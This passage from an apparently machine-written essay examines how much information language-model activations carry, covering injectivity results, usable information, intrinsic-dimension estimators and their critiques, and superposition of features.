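2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two activations differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere.
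3. Training starts from random weights, and the probability that these fall in a set with no volume is zero.
4. Gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 can stretch and bend the spread of possible weights, but it can't squash that spread into a set with no volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. Experiments on trained models were also consistent with it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer, counting two activations as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

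If different prompts always produce different activations, then the activation determines the prompt, $H(D|X) = 0$, and the input bound becomes an equality:

$$H(X) = H(D).$$

So the last activation holds exactly as much Shannon information as the whole text before it. In principle, a single vector after a 50-token prompt contains exactly the prompt's 150 bits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from activations to output distributions, so the full list of next-token probabilities also identifies the prompt.

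The theorem applies to real numbers with unlimited digits, but a computer stores each vector in 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share an activation. Almost all of them are gibberish. If ordinary text carries 3 bits per token, ordinary texts outnumber the vectors only beyond about 21,800 tokens. Below that length, there are enough vectors for each text to have its own.

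Activations can have many more possible values than they need and still lie close together. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models to fewer bits. He found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Even at 4 bits, a vector of 4,096 coordinates has about 16,000 bits, and 20 bits are enough to label a million prompts. The collisions must therefore come from activations that lie very close together rather than from a shortage of possible values. He also found that as the text grew longer, the hardest pairs of prompts to separate moved closer together, relative to how much the prompts differed. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. This is a weaker test of how much precision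 the activations need, because it produces a slightly different network whose activations are still precise.

Even when two activations are guaranteed to differ, the difference may not affect the model's behaviour. For example, two prompts might produce vectors that differ only in the sixth digit and lead to the same behaviour from then on. The equality $H(X) = H(D)$ counts that difference in full, whereas the noise formula would not count it.

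The theorem also does not make the prompt easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs it exactly. In GPT-2 Small, an early model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. But the algorithm needs the activations at every position of one layer to test candidates for the first token, then the second, and so on. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. Trying every 50-token prompt would mean testing about 2⁸⁴⁸ candidates.

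### Knowledge from the weights

Someone might object that the input bound leaves out most of what makes a model's state interesting. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower", a model can draw on facts about Paris, iron and the 1889 World's Fair, none of which is in the prompt. These facts come from the model's billions of weights, which hold far more information than a sentence.

The objection is right that the facts come from the weights, but the facts add nothing to $H(X)$. The weights are the same for every prompt, so someone who has the model and knows the prompt can still predict the activation. Once the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the representation of Paris follows from it, as does everything else the model retrieves. A long list of associations may therefore contain only a few bits of information.

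On the Kolmogorov measure the answer depends on whether the weights come for free. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $d$ for a particular prompt and $x$ for the activation it produces. A program that already has the weights can print the activation by running the model on the prompt, so

$$K(x|\theta) \le K(d|\theta) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the code that runs the model. For a typical 50-token prompt, that is again about 150 bits plus a constant. Without the weights, the shortest program might have to spell out the vector number by number, at a cost of up to 65,536 bits. A human reader of a report doesn't have the weights, so Ji and colleagues' definition could still count an activation as rich relative to that reader. As with the listener who has been blind from birth, the difference between the two systems would then account for most of the ineffability.

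What retrieval and computation do increase is the information that a limited reader can get out of a state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposed a measure of this. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as those that only take a weighted sum of the coordinates. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the lowest average cross-entropy that any of them achieves in predicting $Y$ without seeing the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$ the lowest when it does see the state. The usable information is the difference:

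$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals the Shannon mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ. An encrypted message about an opponent's plans has high mutual information with those plans, but a reader who can't break the code gets no usable information from it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting the message raises its usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, since decryption makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

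A language model does something similar with geography. Suppose each prompt names one of 1,024 equally likely towns, half in the northern hemisphere and half in the southern. The prompt carries 10 bits, and the name determines the hemisphere, so the mutual information between name and hemisphere is 1 bit. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of its inputs, would recover next to none of that bit from the letters of the name, because spelling is a poor guide to latitude. If a middle layer looks up the town and encodes its hemisphere along one direction of the residual stream, a linear probe on that layer recovers almost the full bit. The activation still has at most 10 bits of entropy.

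Information can also become less usable as it passes through a network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) observes that a representation may carry a lot of Shannon information about something but encode it in a form too tangled for a given reader to extract. The packing experiments also show that usable information depends on the reader. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, repaired each shortened model with a little training, and packed new vectors for it. A vector of the same width could deliver 97 tokens to a model with one layer, 400 to one with four, and 1,438 to the full model with 32. The trend held across most of the models in the comparison, although SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, reached 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.

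Usable information is always about some chosen $Y$ for some chosen reader, so an activation has no single total that a defender of the ineffability argument could use in place of $H(X)$. Adding the figures for many different questions would count the same bits repeatedly. For example, anyone who knows that the prompt names Sydney can already work out the hemisphere, the country and the language on the street signs.

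## Low dimension: what the estimates say and whether they can be trusted

Many researchers have estimated how many dimensions a model's activations occupy in the residual stream. In models with between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, the estimate is often around 20. If an activation can be described by 20 numbers, a paragraph might be enough to report them all, even when the input is long enough to supply thousands of bits. That depends on how reliable the estimates are and how many bits each number carries.

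In all these studies, dimension describes a collection of activations, usually those that one layer produces over thousands of texts. A single activation is a point, so it has no dimension of its own.

### Counting directions

Linear dimension is the simplest count. The standard method, principal component analysis, first subtracts the average activation from every activation. It then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances along these directions. Many of them are usually tiny, so a researcher needs some rule for which ones to count. The participation ratio avoids a cut-off by weighting each direction by its variance:

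$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Suppose the activations vary along three directions. If the variances are all 1, the participation ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

A second rule turns the variances into shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ and calculates $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which researchers call the von Neumann entropy. Raising $e$ to this power gives an effective number of directions, about 1.9 for variances of 8, 1 and 1. This entropy is high when the variance covers many directions evenly, whereas $H(X)$ is high when there are many likely states, so despite its name it doesn't measure richness. If a model represented each of the 1,024 equally likely towns by a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, the variance would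 cover 1,023 directions evenly, but the activation would still carry only 10 bits.

Trained transformers commonly have a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest, and these can dominate either count. Suppose 4,095 of 4,096 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and the last has variance 4,095, so its typical swings are about 64 times as large. Including the last coordinate lowers the participation ratio from 4,095 to about 4, and the entropy rule's count from 4,095 to about 128. Researchers can rescale the coordinates or leave out the large ones, but each choice gives a different answer. Variance can't determine which choice is right, because it doesn't measure how much later layers depend on a direction. A direction with little variance can matter a great deal, as seems true of the part of the state that governs reports.

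Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured the von Neumann entropy of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, all of which have 4,096 coordinates. They ran 10,000 prompts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the activation at the last position of each layer. The entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, which means the variance first spreads over more directions and then concentrates in fewer.

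### Curved surfaces

Linear dimension can greatly overstate how many numbers it takes to locate a point. When a sheet of paper is rolled into a scroll, its points vary along three directions, so its linear dimension is 3. But two numbers (how far along the sheet and how far up) still locate any point, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. According to the manifold hypothesis, data with very many coordinates often lie on or near a similar surface, with far fewer dimensions than coordinates.

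Researchers can estimate the dimension of such a surface without unrolling it, by checking how quickly points accumulate with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of points within reach. On a sheet, it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$. The formal version, called the pointwise dimension, is

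$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that an activation falls within distance $r$ of the point $x$. On a $d$-dimensional surface this probability shrinks in proportion to $r^d$.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

A researcher has a finite sample of activations and can't take $r$ to zero, so the usual estimators work with distances between near neighbours. The simplest is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours":

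1. For each activation, find the distances $T_1$ and $T_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Divide the second by the first. If points fill the neighbourhood evenly, the probability that this ratio exceeds a value $a$ is $a^{-d}$, which makes the average of its natural logarithm $1/d$.
3. Average the logarithm over all $n$ activations and take the inverse:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln\frac{T_2(x_j)}{T_1(x_j)}\right]^{-1}.$$

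For example, if three activations have ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.08, the logarithms average 0.0485 and the estimate is about 20.6.

The maximum-likelihood estimator uses the $k$ nearest neighbours of each activation instead of two. Given the distance $T_k$ to the farthest of them, the closer ones should be distributed so that $\ln(T_k/T_i)$ also averages $1/d$, and so

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

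This gives one estimate for each activation. Researchers then combine the estimates, often by averaging their inverses and inverting the result. TwoNN is the special case $k = 2$.

Both methods can mistake noise for dimension. Under a microscope, paper is a tangle of fibres, and an estimator that compares only the closest points on it would return a figure nearer 3 than 2. The Gride estimator addresses this by comparing neighbours farther out, such as the 32nd and the 64th. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the distance to neighbour $n_2$ to the distance to neighbour $n_1$, its probability density is

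$$f(\rho) = \frac{d\,(\rho^d - 1)^{n_2-n_1-1}}{\rho^{(n_2-1)d+1}\,\mathrm{B}(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)},$$

where B is the beta function, which makes the total probability 1. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ this is TwoNN again.

All three depend on ratios that approach 1 as the dimension grows. Under TwoNN's assumptions the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0007 in 1,000. In high dimensions, small departures from the assumptions can therefore change the estimate a lot.

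### The measurements

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator to activations from six fairly small models in three families. The sample included every token position in randomly chosen Wikitext passages, about 1,800 per layer. In each model the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the last one. The peaks below exclude the starting vectors, for which the maximum-likelihood estimates were much higher.

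| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak | Maximum likelihood, peak | Maximum likelihood, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks are between 1.0% and 2.8% of the width and hardly change when the width more than doubles. The maximum-likelihood peaks rise slightly with model size within each family. By these estimates, the width of the residual stream is a very poor guide to how many dimensions the activations occupy.

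In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) covered more models but a narrower range of text. They gave 28 open-weight models multiple-choice questions and simple template tasks such as sums, and recorded the vector at the last position, where the model produces its answer. These vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates, depending on the model, but all three estimators mostly gave dimensions between 5 and 37. They measured the residual stream and the output that each feed-forward network adds to it. The estimates for the feed-forward outputs peaked sharply in the middle layers, while those for the residual stream changed more smoothly, as one would expect of a running total.

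Joshi and colleagues also found that putting more worked examples in the prompt lowered the estimate at the last layer. This may reflect the task more than the model's capacity. When every prompt in the collection follows one template and the answer is a single letter, there is little reason for the last activation to vary in many ways. They acknowledge that the estimators are noisy.

The evidence from larger models comes mainly from *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 50,000 sequences of 100 words from Wikitext, split into five sets of 10,000, and applied TwoNN to the last activation of each sequence at each layer. The six models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and more than 3,500 coordinates per activation. In all six, the estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers at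 a value far below the number of coordinates, and three models also had a later peak.

The estimates rose with the length of the input, from sentences of about 8 to 13 words, to 18-word sentences, to the 100-word sequences. Sentence structure also mattered. Baroni and colleagues compared chains of clauses joined by "and" ("the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting…") with chains of the same clauses joined by "that", where each clause is nested inside the one before. From about the middle layers onwards, the nested sentences had higher estimates in all six models. So the estimates respond to real features of the text. Their growth with length also fits the input bound, since a longer text supplies more information for an activation to carry.

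Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, gave models general questions and recorded the last activation at every step of the answer. At each layer, these activations form a path through activation space. The path's estimated dimension fell with depth, in many cases to below ten. This estimate describes the path of a single answer, so a figure of 8 for it doesn't conflict with a figure of 20 for activations collected from thousands of unrelated texts.

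### How the choice of words changes the answer

The estimates also depend on which words the texts end with. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared 10,000 activations at nouns with 10,000 at prepositions in the model Qwen3-8B. The noun sample had a much higher estimated dimension, but it contained more than 2,600 different nouns, while the other sample contained only about 43 different prepositions. When both samples contained 25 different words with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher estimate. The first result therefore may not mean that the model represents nouns more richly.

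To find out why, Osman and colleagues built eleven collections of 10,000 texts each. In one collection every text ended with the same noun, in another each text ended with a different noun, and the rest fell in between. They then ran Gride with several neighbourhood sizes, up to the 512th neighbour. Activations for the same word in different contexts tend to form a cluster. If the estimator uses $k$ neighbours and the sample has more than $k$ occurrences of each word, all the neighbours can come from one cluster. In this case, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime, the estimate describes how one word's activations vary with context. If there are fewer occurrences, some neighbours must be activations of other words. The estimate then begins to describe how the words are arranged relative to one another, which is the global regime.

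The boundary follows from counting. With $N$ texts and $n$ different words, each word occurs $N/n$ times, so the change begins when

$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

For 10,000 texts and 128 neighbours, the predicted boundary is about 78 words. The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it matched the observed change at every neighbourhood size in all eight models. It also matched with the maximum-likelihood estimator. Below the boundary, adding words lowered the estimate, while above it the estimate rose with more words and then levelled off. In the first comparison, prepositions occurred more than 200 times each on average and nouns about four times each, so the two estimates probably described different things.

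The clustering weakens with depth. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours came from the same word as the activation itself. By the last layers of Qwen3-8B, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied collections.

This result affects the other measurements unequally. In Baroni and colleagues' comparison of nested and unnested clauses, paired sentences ended in the same verb, so the choice of final words can't explain the difference. Their general Wikitext sequences ended in whatever word came hundredth. A sequence ending in "the" probably has close neighbours that also end in "the", while one ending in a rare surname can't have many, so a single average mixes the two regimes. This mixture doesn't seem to cause the peak in the middle layers, since Osman and colleagues found that peak in both regimes. For collections near the boundary, they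 also found a sharper peak in late layers, which they regard as an artefact. The late peaks in three of Baroni and colleagues' models might have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this.

### Too low where it matters

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic criticism, arguing that the estimators do not measure the dimension of neural activations at all. They first tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on data of known dimension, drawing 5,000 random points from a ball and repeating this 20 times for each dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew steeply as the true dimension rose. Using more or fewer neighbours did not remove it. Unused coordinates did not explain it either, since the estimates barely changed when they placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates.

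A short calculation suggests why the estimates are too low in high dimensions. In a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within distance $r$ of the centre is $r^d$. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through the ball, the nearest one is therefore roughly $5{,}000^{-1/d}$ from the centre. This distance is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.65 in 20 and 0.92 in 100, almost as far away as the edge of the ball. The formulas assume that points fill the neighbourhood evenly, but a neighbourhood that large extends past the edge of the data. The number of points then grows more slowly with distance than $r^d$, which makes the estimate too low.

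Schulte and Rügamer also argue that comparing layers by these estimates fails. Researchers knew the estimates were biased low and usually treated them as lower bounds. They thought they could still compare layers, because a ruler that always reads low can show which of two objects is longer.

### A rise that should be impossible

A function is Lipschitz if it can't stretch distances by more than some fixed factor $L$, so that

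$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

Matrix multiplication, the usual activation functions, softmax, the usual forms of normalisation and the additions to the residual stream are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. A Lipschitz function can fold, flatten or stretch a two-dimensional sheet, but it can't turn the sheet into a three-dimensional solid.

The proof uses the definition of pointwise dimension. Every point within distance $r$ of $x$ maps to a point within distance $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Dividing the logarithms of these probabilities by $\log r$, which is negative for small $r$, reverses the inequality. The factor $L$ adds only a constant to the logarithm of the radius, which becomes negligible relative to $\log r$ as $r$ shrinks. So the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most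 the dimension at $x$, and the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

In the image networks that Schulte and Rügamer examined, and in the three language models, the estimate rose in the early layers before falling. The true value cannot rise, so a consistent bias can't explain the increase. Schulte and Rügamer considered whether the data might lie on several separate surfaces, such as one for each kind of image. But the theorem holds on each surface separately, and the estimates still rose when they looked at one category of image at a time.

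The theorem does not cover standard attention in general, because attention can stretch distances without limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the claim to that case, which seems reasonable for a trained model.

The argument has a more serious gap for language models. The theorem compares a layer's output with everything that the layer received, but the activation at the last position also depends on the previous layer's activations at all earlier positions. The dimension of a whole row of the table can't rise, but the dimension of its last cell can, because attention brings in information from other cells. Suppose that each word of a two-word text could be varied continuously with its own dial. The last cell would start with the value of the second dial and have dimension 1. After attention copied in the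 value of the first dial, the cell would have dimension 2, while the row would have dimension 2 throughout. The studies of language models measured single cells, as did Schulte and Rügamer's experiments on them. The contradiction remains for image networks whose layers they recorded whole.

### The exact answer is zero

Schulte and Rügamer have a separate argument for language models that doesn't depend on Lipschitz functions. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of each length and the set of all prompts is countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A deterministic model produces one activation for each prompt, position and layer. The activations that a layer can ever produce therefore form a countable set of separate points, and the dimension of such a set is exactly zero. In terms of the definition, if an activation occurs with probability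 $c$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$ however small the ball becomes, and

$$\lim_{r \to 0}\frac{\log c}{\log r} = 0.$$

So the true dimension is zero at every layer, and estimates of 20 are far from it. The gap is even larger for the table of starting vectors. The table is a finite list of points, yet Ma and colleagues estimate its dimension to be close to the full width of the model.

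Schulte and Rügamer confine this result to text. Pixels are also stored as discrete values, but it makes sense to imagine an image halfway between two others, whereas there is no word halfway between "cat" and "because".

The result is correct, but it doesn't make the estimates meaningless. A newspaper photograph consists of finitely many dots of ink, so its dimension is zero if we treat each dot as a point. It's still informative to say that the dots lie on a flat page, because at distances larger than the gaps between them, the number of dots within a given distance grows as it would for points on a page. The definition takes $r$ to zero, but the estimators work at the distance between sampled activations. The estimates could still reflect how activations are arranged at that distance, even though the strict dimension is zero.

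### What the estimates might measure instead

Even if the estimates don't track the true dimension, they show a similar rise and fall in many independently trained models, and this pattern needs an explanation. Schulte and Rügamer looked for one in the distances that enter the formulas. From one early layer to the next, activations for different prompts move apart, and the distance to the first neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the 64th. This raises the estimate. For example, if the distances to an activation's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 11, the logarithm of their ratio corresponds to a dimension of about 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the dimension rises to about 20.5. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grow slightly faster than the distances to nearer ones, so the estimates fall a little.

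They then looked for the cause of the separation. The width is the same at every layer of a language model, so it can't be the cause. The angles between activations also changed little. Their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. The activations grew longer with depth, in much the same pattern as the distances. But lengthening every activation by the same factor would leave the ratios of distances unchanged, so growth alone can't explain the estimates, and the activations must also spread out in new directions.

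Across layers, the von Neumann entropy follows a curve that closely resembles that of the intrinsic dimension estimates, in both the language models and the image networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance covers the linear directions of the space. They recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates, and propose that any future estimator should at least give values that do not rise across Lipschitz layers.

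Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the curves have similar shapes, rising and then mostly falling, and many quantities in a transformer do the same. They present no theorem connecting the two measures and call for further work on the connection. If they are right, the peak in the middle layers shows that activations there spread over more directions than activations near the output, but not that the activations lie on a surface with 20 coordinates.

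### From dimensions to bits

Suppose, despite all this, that activations did lie on a 20-dimensional surface. The number of bits they hold would still depend on how finely each of the 20 coordinates varies. If a coordinate covers a certain range and the system can tell apart differences down to a certain resolution, it has range/resolution distinguishable levels. With $d$ coordinates of this kind,

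$$\text{bits} \approx d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{range}}{\text{resolution}}\right).$$

Twenty coordinates can hold at most 20 bits with two levels each, as in the example for the noise formula, 20 × 5 = 100 bits with 32 levels each, and 20 × 16 = 320 bits with 65,536 levels each. The activations reach these maximums only if they use all combinations of levels equally often. At 3 bits per token, ordinary prose would need about 33 tokens to convey 100 bits and about 107 to convey 320.

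The definition of dimension leads to the same formula. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the probability of an activation falling within distance $r$ of a given point shrinks like $r^d$. Learning that the activation lies within that distance therefore gives about $d \log_2(1/r)$ bits, with $r$ measured as a fraction of the whole range. Each halving of $r$ adds $d$ bits, so the total depends on the smallest $r$ as well as on the dimension.

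The information in a language model's activations stops growing with finer resolution once every region contains a single activation, so the strict dimension is zero and the total information is the entropy of the text. For example, the activations for a thousand tokens at 3 bits each have a dimension of exactly zero but hold 3,000 bits.

Low dimension at a finer scale doesn't imply little information either. For example, a single angle $\theta$ can determine each point on a curve in 4,096 dimensions. The first two coordinates are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the next two are $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and so on, with the angle doubling each time. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, but which half of the circle each pair lies in gives one more binary digit of $\theta$, so the 2,048 pairs give up to 2,048 bits. The variance is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, so the linear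 dimension is as high as it can be. Activations in language models presumably look nothing like this, but the example shows that few intrinsic dimensions don't always mean few bits.

Sample size limits what the published estimates can show about bits. In a sample of 10,000 activations, the region that reaches out to an activation's nearest neighbour typically has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so locating an activation to within that region takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$ bits. It takes about 11 bits with the 1,800 activations per layer in Mabrok's study, and only about 7 if the region extends to the 64th nearest neighbour in a sample of 10,000. The estimates therefore describe how activations are arranged only at resolutions of up to about 13 bits. A 100-word sequence carries perhaps 400 bits. Estimating the dimension at the resolution needed to tell all such sequences apart would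 take something like $2^{400}$ activations, which is not feasible.

If the surface had 20 dimensions at every scale, holding 400 bits would mean specifying each coordinate to about one part in a million. Differences that fine might not affect anything the model does, which would make much of the information unusable. Alternatively, activations that look alike in a sample of 10,000 may differ in many more than 20 ways at closer range, and the information might then be usable. The estimates are the same in both cases.

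Ma and colleagues likewise argue that low dimension doesn't mean little information. The estimated dimension of their paths fell with depth, while a quantity they call information volume rose. They conclude that deeper layers remove irrelevant variation and strengthen what matters for the task. Information volume can't be Shannon information about the text, because the input bound holds at every layer. It may be closer to usable information, which computation can increase. When they compared models, lower dimension didn't reliably go with better reasoning.

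Mabrok derives a consequence for language from the dimension itself. If activations lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ and volume $V$, and each of $M$ tokens stands for one region of it, then the average distortion $D$ from replacing an activation by a token satisfies

$$D \ge c_k \left(\frac{V}{M}\right)^{2/k},$$

where $c_k$ depends only on $k$. With 20 dimensions, doubling the vocabulary lowers this bound by only about 7%. Mabrok concludes that natural language is a coarse version of a richer structure inside the model. That holds for a single token, but there are $M^m$ possible reports of $m$ tokens, so if $M$ is 100,000, each extra token lowers the bound by a factor of about 3, and 20 tokens would in principle specify each of the 20 coordinates to one part in 100,000. The theorem also presupposes the smooth surface whose existence Schulte and Rügamer dispute.

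A low estimate justifies the modest conclusion that, among the texts in the sample, activations that lie close together differ in fewer ways than the model's width would allow. It doesn't put an upper limit on $H(X)$, so a critic of the ineffability argument can't use it to show that the state would fit in a short report. Evidence that the estimates are too low doesn't help a defender of the argument much either, because the input bound would still apply even if the true dimension were 200 instead of 20.

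An estimate of 20 also doesn't mean that the same 20 quantities describe every activation. On a curved surface, the directions in which a point can move change from place to place, as north and east point different ways in Lima and Oslo. Activations for legal contracts might vary in one set of 20 ways, and activations for recipes in a different 20. To interpret a list of 20 numbers, a reader would also need to know which part of the surface they applied to.

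## Superposition and the number of features active at once

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, often treat an activation as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property, such as "this text is in French" or "this is about a dog". A language model can use a very large number of features, but only a few are active in any one activation, so different texts can vary in different ways. If this is right, we can estimate richness by counting the possible combinations of active features.

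### More directions than coordinates

Let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $f_i$ its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is then

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

A space with 4,096 coordinates can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than 4,096 features as directions in this space, some of those directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

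Directions in a wide space can overlap very little. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016, which is an angle of 89°. Among a million random directions, even the closest pair has a similarity of only about 0.12, or 83°. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes the Welch bound, which gives a lower limit on the largest overlap in a set of directions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is also about 0.016. For any fixed maximum overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width of the space.

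The cost of overlap is interference. The simplest way to read off the strength of feature $i$ is to take the inner product of the activation with $w_i$:

$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,\langle w_i, w_j\rangle.$$

The sum on the right is the error from the other features. Absent features have $f_j = 0$ and contribute nothing, so the error stays small as long as few features are active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the expected interference depends on both how often the other features are present and how much they overlap.

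### The toy models of 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes experiments on whether a network would learn to do this. The network compressed a list of feature values $f$ into fewer coordinates $x = Wf$ and was trained to reconstruct the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

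With five features and two coordinates, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, the proportion of inputs on which a given feature is zero. When features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own coordinate. At 80% sparsity it stored all but the least important. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

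Shi and colleagues use a smaller case to show why sparsity matters. Suppose two independent features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network has one coordinate, which stores $x = f_1 - f_2$. If we read a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, we make a mistake only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. If $p$ is 0.05, this is one input in 400. A network that stored the first feature exactly and dropped the second would miss the second on one input in 20. Since both features are misread when they occur together, sharing the coordinate gives a total error of $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for dropping the second feature, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

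The decoder in this example is nonlinear. The best linear decoder accounts for only half of the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. As with usable information, what can be recovered from the coordinate depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition of superposition that requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

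Sometimes no readout can recover the features. If three feature directions in a plane are 120° apart, a ReLU readout exactly recovers any feature that is active alone. But if all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, later proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error that nearly meet when features are very rare, confirming some of the 2022 findings. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) presents a theory for large numbers of features, which predicts a critical width that separates partial from full representation. This width grows in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor, and experimental results matched the theory. The transition comes later when features occur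 at unequal rates, because the frequent ones take up more space.

A language model also has to compute with its features, which seems to be harder than storing them. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the best explicit constructions for computing in superposition handle a number of features that grows nearly with the square of the width. For one family of simple logical tasks, Shi and colleagues show that the limit is proportional to $d^2/\log d$, where $d$ is the layer's width. If we ignore the unknown constant, this is between one and two million for a width of 4,096. A repertoire of a million features is therefore near this limit, although the limit is for a special family of tasks and might not apply to what language models do.

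### How many features can be active together

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, deals with recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, apply its main theorem to language models. Let $M$ be the number of features the model can use, $k$ the number active at once, and $d$ the number of coordinates. Then there are directions from which a reader can recover every combination of up to $k$ features exactly, provided that

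$$k \log\frac{M}{k} \le c\,d,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The reader's method is to consider all the lists of strengths that would produce the activation and choose the one with the smallest total.

For a million features with 64 active, the left side is $64 \times \ln(15{,}625) \approx 618$, about 15% of a width of 4,096. The total number of features appears only inside the logarithm, so ten times as many features would raise 618 to about 765. Doubling the number of active features would raise it to about 1,150.

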